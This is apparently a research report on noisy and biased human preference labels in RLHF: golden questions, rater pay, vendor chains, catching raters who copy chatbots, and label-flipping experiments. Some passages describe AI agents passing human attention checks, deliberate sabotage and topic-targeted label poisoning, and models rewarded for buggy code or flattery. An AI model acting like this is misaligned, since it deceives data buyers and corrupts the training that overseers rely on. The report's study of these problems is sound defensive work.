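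A weak signal is a problem even for raters who don't mind risk. In theory, one check is enough to keep them careful if pay depends on it steeply enough, but the required steepness is inversely proportional to how much the signal responds to care. For an expert's opinion on 60–40 pairs, pay would have to be more than 22 times as steep as for the self-consistency check in the table. Few people would take a job whose pay depended so heavily on a nearly random result.

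### A pass mark, worked through

Golden questions have known answers, so they avoid the problem of divided opinion. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of them right. A rater who guesses on 30% of tasks, and guesses correctly half the time, gets 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. If a vendor hides 20 golden questions in a week's work and pays a bonus for at least 17 correct answers, about 98% of careful raters and 48% of guessers earn it.

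A mark of 18 would cut the guessers' share to 26%, but 8% of careful raters would miss the bonus too. With more questions, the vendor can raise the mark without making careful raters miss the bonus.

| Golden questions | Pass mark | Careful raters who pass | Raters guessing on 30% who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 98% | 48% |
| 50 | 44 | 99% | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 99% | 1.5% |

As with flags for chatbot use, mistakes add up over time. A careful rater who takes the 20-question test every week has a 57% chance of failing at least once in a year.

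### Why raters who respond weaken the test

The table treats each rater's habits as fixed. In that case, standard statistics predicts that the test will misjudge raters exponentially less often as the number of questions grows. But raters who know the rule can adjust to it, and a longer test makes it safer for them to aim just above the passing score.

Suppose the vendor keeps the pass mark at 85%. With 20 questions, a rater has to be careful on every task to have a 98% chance of passing. With 100 questions, the same rater can guess on 9% of tasks and still have that chance, and with 1,000, on about 17%. Because a longer test measures accuracy more precisely, the rater can save effort by guessing more often without raising the risk of failing.

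The vendor can respond by moving the pass mark closer to the accuracy it wants, but then a rater who delivers that accuracy is more likely to fail through bad luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues calculate how far above the mark a rater will aim. The expected gain from a little more care is the bonus multiplied by the resulting rise in the chance of passing. Plotted against quality, this gain forms a bell curve centred near the pass mark, with a width proportional to 1/√n. The rater adds care until the gain no longer justifies the extra effort, which happens at a distance of order √(log n / n) above the mark. At that point, the chance of failing is of order 1/√(n log n).

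In the standard calculation, the distance between the rater and the pass mark stays the same as the number of golden questions grows, so the chance of failing falls sharply. Here the distance also shrinks, so although golden questions still work, a vendor that doubles their number should expect only a modest gain.

The proof assumes that the rater knows the rule and calculates well. Real raters often don't know how many hidden questions they face or what the pass mark is. This uncertainty might make some of them more careful than the theory predicts, but it would also make the bonus seem to depend on luck.

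### What makes a good golden question

Liu, Cai and colleagues draw two criteria for golden questions from the theory. The answer must be certain, because otherwise raters can fail the test for honest disagreement. The question must also look like the ordinary tasks, because raters who can spot the test will save their effort for it.

To find such questions cheaply, the researchers score every pair with a trained reward model and keep the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They suggest having human experts filter the selected pairs, and recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, since raters can more easily learn to recognise a small set. Because these questions are easy, a rater who skims may still pick the right answer when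 one reply is plainly dangerous, then go wrong on subtler pairs.

The experiment tested how much hiding the test questions matters. Ninety people recruited through Prolific each read nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each. Two pairs were golden test questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The golden pairs looked like the rest for 45 participants, while the other 45 saw the same pairs with an extra line saying that this was an attention check and which answer to select. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score them.

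| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: both golden answers right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: at least one golden answer wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gap between better and worse raters was four points wider with the disguised questions, as the theory predicts, but this difference could easily be chance. Each person had only seven scored pairs, so one mistake lowers their score by 14 points. Even if half of each group had failed the test, which would give the most precise estimate, the difference would have a standard error of about five points.

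Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the experiment shows that golden questions help identify good raters, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters with and without a bonus for accuracy. Without AI help, raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI help, raters offered the bonus did slightly worse than those who weren't, but that difference could also be due to chance.

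Perhaps those raters were already trying hard, or lacked knowledge that a bonus couldn't give them. Before a vendor adds a bonus, it could give a few raters unlimited time on the golden questions. If they still fail, the vendor needs different raters or better instructions.

### A chatbot can pass too

A golden question tests whether an answer is right, regardless of whether a person or a chatbot gave it. A chatbot that gets 95% of golden questions right passes the 17-out-of-20 test as often as a careful person does. Choosing the questions with a reward model makes a chatbot more likely to pass, because the reward model selects pairs that are easy for a language model to judge.

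The same is true of the attention checks that Westwood's survey agent passed. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites tests by the research firm CloudResearch in which AI agents did about as well on such checks as typical participants.

Accurate chatbots also weaken raters' incentive to be careful. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies raters who can either accept an AI's answer or check it. If the AI is wrong on 2% of tasks, a rater who checks every answer and catches every error raises their accuracy by only two percentage points. To make ten cents' worth of checking worthwhile, the company would have to pay $5 per correct answer. If the AI is wrong on 0.5% of tasks, the company would have to pay $20. The paper proves that every payment rule based only on accuracy, including golden questions and agreement with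 other raters, eventually becomes unaffordable as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

They propose planting tasks that the AI gets wrong and paying raters a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for checking then depends on how many such tasks the company plants rather than on how often the AI errs on its own. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) applies a related idea by concentrating bonus money on cases where the AI has low confidence.

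In Yin, Su and Li's setting, the company supplies the AI assistant and can make it err on purpose. A lab whose raters secretly use chatbots cannot make those chatbots err, so it would have to collect questions that people answer correctly but current chatbots get wrong, and replace them as chatbots improve. Yin and colleagues consider this second best because such questions may not resemble the rest of the work.

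A lab can instead look for information that a chatbot could not have supplied. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the buyer first label the tasks with a chatbot. Among tasks that the chatbot gave the same label, the buyer then checks whether two raters agree more often on the same task than on two different ones. Honest raters should, because they notice things in a task that the chatbot's label doesn't capture. Raters who copy the chatbot tend to score near zero on this comparison.

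The researchers tested this on 10,461 preference pairs, replacing some raters with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. They measured how often a genuine rater scored higher than a cheat, where 50% is no better than chance. Their method averaged 85%, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 70% for the best of the older methods.

The method works best if the buyer correctly guesses which chatbot the cheating raters use. It is designed to catch raters who copy outright, and may miss one who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. It also depends on honest raters sharing some judgment that chatbots lack. The 2025 tests found this difference with GPT-4 and four smaller models, but a newer model that predicts human preferences better would leave less of it to detect.

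### When a vendor stands in between

Both Liu papers model one company and one rater. Neither tests a subcontracting chain, so extending their reasoning to one is speculative, but it suggests how an incentive for careful work could fail to reach the rater. A vendor is both the lab's agent and the raters' principal. If the lab tests only the batches it receives, its bonus goes to the vendor, and the vendor decides what the rater earns.

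Suppose a lab checks 100 labels from each batch and pays the vendor a $10,000 bonus if at least 90 are right. The vendor's 200 raters each label an equal share. If one rater starts guessing on 30% of tasks and their accuracy falls by 13.5 percentage points, the batch's accuracy falls by 13.5 ÷ 200, or about 0.07 points. The chance of earning the bonus falls by less than one percentage point. Even if the vendor split the whole bonus equally, at $50 each, that rater would lose less than 50 cents on average and save hours of reading. If the vendor pays a flat rate and keeps the bonus, the rater loses nothing.

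The vendor could restore the incentive by testing and paying each rater individually. It can follow one person across many projects and so build up far more checks than a single lab could. But it may be cheaper to win the bonus by sending its best raters to the batches it expects the lab to inspect, or by teaching all its raters to recognise the golden questions. Each additional subcontractor faces the same choice, with less money left to pay for careful work.

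A lab that wants its bonus to reach raters could plant its own golden questions, ask the vendor for each rater's results, and require by contract that part of the bonus go to those who pass. The vendor would need to identify each rater by a stable code, though not necessarily by name. Rented accounts would still undermine this, because the code would follow the account rather than the person using it, and linked accounts can defeat checks based on agreement between raters. The lab would also have to verify what raters were paid. It could ask a sample of them, but confidentiality rules on many projects now make that difficult.

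## What wrong preference labels do to a trained model: controlled experiments

Some wrong labels will reach the lab however carefully a vendor tests and pays its raters. To measure their effect, researchers deliberately reverse some of the labels in a set of preference pairs, train a model on the result and see how much worse it gets. They know how many labels they reversed, whereas nobody outside the vendors and labs can say how many labels in commercial data are wrong. But they also choose which labels to reverse, so their results apply to real raters only if those raters make similar mistakes.

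### How random errors shrink a score gap

Suppose that a share p of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that random slips then reverse a share ε (epsilon) of the labels. The share of recorded labels that favour A is:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The first term counts the votes for A that stay unchanged, and the second counts the votes for B that are flipped to A. If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the result is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, lowering the preference for A from 90% to 74% cuts its lead from about 2.2 points to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by less than half the correct margin.

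In general, random errors multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This factor is positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so within that limit random errors weaken a preference but don't reverse it.

| Share of labels reversed at random | Labels that favour A | A's lead in points | Labels needed to settle a close comparison |
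|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column is approximate and follows from a general rule of statistics that detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many observations. The same increase in noise therefore requires a larger proportional increase in labels when the noise rate is already high. A lab whose noise rate rises from 10% to 20% needs less than twice as many labels to compensate, but a rise from 30% to 40% requires four times as many.

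A smaller gap in scores also changes the chatbot less. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the odds of producing A instead of B grow exponentially with A's lead in score. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving A nine times as often as B with clean labels, but less than three times as often with 20% noise. The lab could compensate by weakening the penalty, but the chatbot would then also respond more strongly to accidental errors in the scores.

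### Why a lean in the errors is worse

Real raters probably find some pairs harder than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the same formula but gives each pair its own ε. This matters because ε can be above one half for some kinds of pair even when it is low overall.

If raters mislabel 5% of ordinary pairs but 70% of the pairs in which the better answer is much shorter, and those pairs make up a tenth of the data, the overall noise rate is only 11.5%. When the true preference for the better answer is 90%, that answer still leads by 1.8 points on an ordinary pair. On a pair where it is much shorter, only 34% of the labels favour it, and it trails by 0.66 points.

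Buying more labels does not fix this. Increasing the number of labels on such pairs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the margin of error in the lab's estimate of the raters' preference from about nine percentage points to about one, but the estimate is still centred on 34%, so the lab becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

Training can also exaggerate a small bias in the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared a training set with reward models trained on it, and found signs that the models had turned modest skews in the human labels into stronger preferences. Removing the skew can do harm too, because users sometimes want a longer answer. In one study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, balancing the data for length made the reward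 model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

A similar threshold applies when a program marks each answer right or wrong, as in training on coding problems. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reinforcement learning, that the outcome depends on the grader's chance of passing a correct answer minus its chance of passing a wrong one. Wrong answers eventually disappear if this difference is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. For a grader that reverses each verdict with probability ε, the difference is again 1 − 2ε.

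The experiments fit this fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when the grader wrongly failed 5% of correct programs and wrongly passed 5% of faulty ones. The peak was 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. A grader with 50% errors of both kinds gives no information about correctness, so the 0.781 must come from what the model could already do, its training to format answers properly, or chance. Measured from that baseline, the model trained with 30% errors kept about four-fifths of the gain it made with 5% errors. The runs used a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

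*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real test suites that let some faulty programs through. On average, training did not make the models produce more such programs. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to genuine bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance by analysing the code. Training can therefore reward mistakes on a particular kind of task even when the average shows no problem.

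### Google's 2024 experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how the noise rate in preference labels affects a language model. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a conversation. Their standard of truth was a reward model, an 11-billion-parameter T5 that they had trained on human preference pairs.

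For each prompt, the small model wrote eight answers, and the researchers grouped them at random into four pairs. They used the large model's scores to label the better answer in each pair. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels and trained the small model on the resulting data with DPO. The large model compared the trained model's answers to new prompts with those of the untrained version. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the large model preferred the trained model's answer. The researchers repeated each run five to ten times with different random seeds.

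They corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise reverses each label with the same probability. What they call stochastic noise produces more errors when two answers are close in quality, as one would expect from a person who finds the choice hard. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each answer's score before the scores are compared, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

As noise increased, the win rate fell slowly at first and then faster, roughly as expected from the arithmetic. Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but at 50% noise the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

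Later papers often quote the steepest part of this curve as if it described the whole. Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that a 10-point increase in noise "can lead to" a 30-point drop, and Xu, Ye and colleagues repeat the figure in their introduction. Neither group says there that the figure applies only to data already more than 40% wrong. A vendor that promised a 30-point gain from cutting a lab's noise rate from 25% to 15% would be exaggerating at least threefold. Gao and colleagues put the noise rate of commonly used data at 20 to 40%, so most labs are probably on the gentler part of the curve, though the worst datasets are close to the steep part.

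The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters, not the type. Their results support this, but the conclusion does not extend to biased raters. Under all three kinds, the better answer has at least an even chance of winning each comparison. None favours long, confident or flattering answers, so none can reverse the ranking for a whole class of pairs.

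The type of noise did matter when the researchers tried to clean the data. They dropped pairs whose answers had similar scores, which they expected to be mislabeled most often. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this removed more than half of the data and still improved the model under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It didn't help with random noise, because random errors are just as common among easy pairs as among hard ones. A lab with a careless annotator therefore has to identify that person, since dropping hard pairs leaves their mistakes on easy pairs. The filter also relied on the large model's true scores, whereas a real lab would have to use a reward model trained on the noisy labels.

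Two common ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely also failed. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally gave no protection, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did significant harm.

One limit of the experiment is that its model, with 770 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. The researchers expected the results to hold for larger models and other training methods, but did not test this. A more basic problem is that the standard of truth was itself a large model trained on human labels. If the people who supplied those labels favoured long answers, the large model would have learned to favour them too, and the experiment would count that preference as correct. "Zero noise" therefore means perfect agreement with the large model, which also determined the win rates. The experiment measures the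 damage caused by labels that disagree with the large model, but it can't detect faults in that model's own preferences.

### Training that allows for wrong labels

If a lab knows that some labels are wrong, it can build that knowledge into the training formula. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for labels that are wrong at a fixed rate. Ordinary training adjusts the model most on pairs where its prediction differs most from the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but in noisy data many of those pairs are mislabelled.

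Their correction reduces the push on such pairs. If the model scores the rejected answer five points above the chosen one, ordinary training pushes at 99% of full strength to reverse that ranking. The corrected formula, set for a noise rate of 20%, pushes at only 2% and concentrates instead on pairs whose scores are closer together. The lab does not need to know the exact noise rate, because the theory still holds if the lab overestimates it.

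Wang and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. They randomly reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, on top of the errors already in the dataset, and used GPT-5 to judge the results. Ordinary DPO's win rate over the starting model fell from 85.4% to 80.4% and then to 69.8%. With the correction, the win rate fell from 90.8% to 90.4% and then to 85.6%. On two 8-billion-parameter models, the correction also helped when no errors were added, raising one win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% and the other from 56.3% to 60.6%.

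These large gains depend on the assumption that one answer in each pair is truly better and that everyone would agree if nobody made mistakes. In one demonstration, the researchers generated labels for a single pair at a noise rate of 40%. An ordinary reward model settled on a 60% preference for the better answer, while the corrected one moved towards certainty. The corrected model is right if the 40% are mistakes. But the labels would look the same if 40% of people honestly preferred the other answer, and the correction would then remove their preference. A lab could reasonably use the correction for questions of fact, but should be much more careful with questions of tone.

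Xu, Ye and colleagues studied the harder case, in which errors depend on the content. They used a small program to give each pair of answers a probability of having its label reversed, based on features such as the answers' length. They then reversed every label whose probability exceeded a threshold, so certain kinds of pair were always mislabeled and others never were. During training, their correction method, FA-DPO, estimates the probability that each pair is mislabeled. If that estimate exceeds 50%, FA-DPO can treat the rejected answer as the better one.

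| Model and data | Labels reversed | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, HH_Golden | 0% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, HH_Golden | 10% | 34.1% | 88.9% |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, HH_Golden | 40% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 20% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.1% | 68.5% |

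The second row shows what happened when the researchers reversed a tenth of the labels. Ordinary training left the model worse than its starting version, with a win rate of 34%. Yet the model still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly, down from 98.9%. A lab that checked only ranking accuracy would have seen a modest decline and missed how much worse the model's writing had become.

This loss shouldn't be taken as typical of biased errors, though. In the HH_Golden dataset, the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, which Xu, Ye and colleagues think makes ordinary training especially fragile. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the same small model's win rate fell only seven points when they reversed 10% of the labels. It fell to 56% with 20% reversed but was 65% with 30%, so individual results are erratic.

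FA-DPO also had an advantage that a real lab would lack, because the simulated errors followed patterns in the kind of features the method examines, such as length. The researchers gave it only some of those features to make the test more realistic, but actual raters may err for reasons unrelated to an answer's length. The labels alone also don't show whether raters chose longer answers by mistake or because they liked them, so someone has to judge a sample of the pairs more carefully.

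A correction designed for the wrong kind of error can be worse than no correction. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Dr.DPO handled random errors well. When they reversed 40% of the labels in the Anthropic data, it had a win rate of 81.6%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary DPO. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr.DPO on a different model with errors that favoured shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, it ranked pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO did. A lab that doesn't know what kind of errors its raters make therefore takes a risk if it chooses a correction based on tests with random errors.

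### Reversing the labels a model disputes

All of these experiments add artificial errors. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for errors already in human data. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets, then compared the labels with the model's predictions. The two differed for 25% of the labels in Anthropic's conversation data and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. They reversed all of these labels and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each version of the data.

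On the conversation data, reversing the disputed labels raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On the summaries, it rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, chance could produce a difference of about two points, so the gain on the conversation data is probably real, but the gain on the summaries may not be.

The first result suggests that many of the disputed labels, though not necessarily all, were wrong and had cancelled most of the benefit of training. The reward model learned the pattern that most labels shared, and the method treated labels that didn't fit it as errors. This works well when the errors are scattered. But if most raters had wrongly favoured long answers, the reward model would have learned that preference too, and "correcting" the few raters who got it right would have made the dataset more biased.

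The same paper has some of the best evidence about chatbot labels. When GPT-4o supplied every label, the trained model's win rate was 49.2% on the conversations and 59.2% on the summaries. The paper compares these with 55.7% and 60.2% for human labels, but those figures come from data with the disputed labels reversed. GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the original human labels, with differences of 1.8 and 0.2 points that are within the range of chance. This is mildly reassuring about average quality for a lab whose raters secretly used GPT-4o, but the win rates don't show whether the two sets of labels had the same faults.

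The researchers then tried to repair the chatbot labels with a small number of simulated human labels. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, used it to identify doubtful pairs, relabelled some of them, gave the new labels extra weight, and repeated the process. Relabelling 6% of the conversation data this way led to a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 52.5% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. The simulated labels came from the corrected dataset, so a lab with hurried raters should expect worse results. But the comparison suggests that a lab with a limited budget for careful raters should spend it on the pairs that a model identifies as doubtful.

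### Safety behaviour

Most of these win rates measure whether an answer is helpful or well written, but Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined safety in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs in which one answer was safer than the other, reversed up to 40% of the labels and tested the models on clean data. Ordinary DPO performed markedly worse as the share of reversed labels rose.

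Safety training might be fragile because so few of a model's neurons carry the safe behaviour that a small change in the wrong direction could undo it. In experiments for a training method called ShaPO, disturbing fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons, chosen for their connection with safety, caused more than 80% of the worst-case damage the researchers could do. ShaPO trains the model to stay safe when those neurons change slightly. It made models more robust, especially when combined with methods that correct for bad data.

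Wrong labels can matter even when they are uncommon, because they may fall mostly on one subject. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) used models with fewer than a billion parameters and found that reversing labels on a single topic can harm a model's behavior on that topic in particular.

The overall noise rate is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of ordinary pairs but 60% of the pairs on certain safety questions, which make up 5% of the data. The overall noise rate is then 12.5%, only 2.5 points higher than if raters mislabelled 10% of all pairs. On Gao and colleagues' curve, that increase would lower the win rate by less than 2.5 points, which a lab could easily overlook. But on the safety questions, a true 90% preference for the safer answer would be recorded as 42%, and the reward model would learn to favour the more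 dangerous answer.

The chatbots trained on reversed preference labels in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the largest commercial chatbots. A larger model might be less affected by wrong labels because it has already learned more about which answers are correct. It might also be better at learning what biased raters prefer. Only an experiment at that scale could show which effect is stronger.

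### Matching raters' mistakes to the experiments

Nobody has measured what kinds of error each bad practice produces at a real vendor, so the table is an informed guess about which experiments come closest to those errors.

| Practice | Likely kind of error | Closest experiment | Do more labels of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Errors spread evenly over all pairs | Random noise in Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | Yes |
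| Haste | More slips on hard pairs, and a lean towards easy clues such as length | Stochastic noise in Gao and colleagues; length-based errors in *Learning Where It Matters* | Only with the slips |
| Lack of expertise | Plausible wrong answers win in subjects the rater does not know | Content-based errors in Xu, Ye and colleagues | No |
| Hidden chatbot use | The chatbot's own lean, repeated by every rater who uses it | GPT-4o's labels in Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | No |

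These experiments cover random clicking better than any other practice, and it is also the least dangerous. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time. If a tenth of a project's raters do this and the rest are wrong on 20% of pairs, the noise rate rises from 20% to 23%. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this would lower the win rate by less than three points.

The contractor who told 404 Media about sabotaging AI training doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. The doubt was justified, because if 299 colleagues are wrong on 20% of their pairs and the saboteur always picks the worse answer, the noise rate rises by less than 0.3 percentage points. But in a team of ten specialists, one such person would raise it by eight points. If the saboteur were the only rater for some subject, every label on that subject would be wrong.

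Errors caused by haste are harder to classify. Some are slips on close pairs, which stochastic noise simulates, but others may favour long or confident answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress at work could have a similar effect. Raters under sustained strain might come to reward different answers, and those with the same employer and deadlines might all shift in the same direction. They point out that a shift in the average would distort the data even if each rater's state were independent of the others'. They propose tests but do not run them, and most of the evidence about strain comes from people who moderate disturbing content, so this is only a reasonable hypothesis.

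When raters lack expertise, their errors depend on the subject and on how convincing the wrong answer is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists favoring fluent wrong answers as a common fault in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Simply hiring more raters, which the book does not recommend, is unlikely to help. If most laypeople would pick the wrong answer about a drug, the majority of a hundred laypeople will almost certainly pick it too.

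*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the difference between random human error and chatbot bias. An answer's true quality is a weighted sum of 20 features. The simulated human uses the correct weights but adds random noise to each comparison, while the simulated AI labeller uses slightly wrong weights and no noise. The AI therefore gives the same label every time it sees a pair, whereas the human's label can change. Real chatbots are less consistent, but the simulation shows why a second label from the same chatbot adds so little information.

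The weaker a human preference is, the less hidden chatbot use it takes to reverse it. Suppose honest raters choose the more flattering of two answers 30% of the time and a chatbot always chooses it. The flattering answer wins most of the comparisons once the chatbot supplies more than about 29% of the labels. If honest raters choose it 45% of the time, about 9% is enough. Chatbots are known to prefer their own style, and that preference could decide many comparisons in which human raters are almost evenly split.

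The experiments cover other kinds of damage poorly or not at all. Most of them reverse labels on pairs of answers that a model wrote, so they can't show what happens when spam or chatbot text enters the data as an example answer. They also don't cover a rater in Kenya working on a rented Italian account, who may give an honest and careful opinion from the wrong population. No label is wrong in that case, so there are no reversed labels to correct.

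For alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, the kind of error matters more than these win rates show. A chatbot can learn to be generally helpful from data with many random mistakes. But honesty, caution and resistance to flattery depend on pairs in which the worse answer is more appealing, which hurried or unqualified raters are most likely to get wrong. If the lab has similar raters test the finished model, they may approve of the same faults.

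A lab that has specialists regrade a sample of its data can look for subjects in which most labels are wrong by calculating the noise rate for each subject. With 100 pairs per subject, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is enough to identify a subject where 65% of the labels are wrong. Identifying one at 55% would take about 400 pairs.
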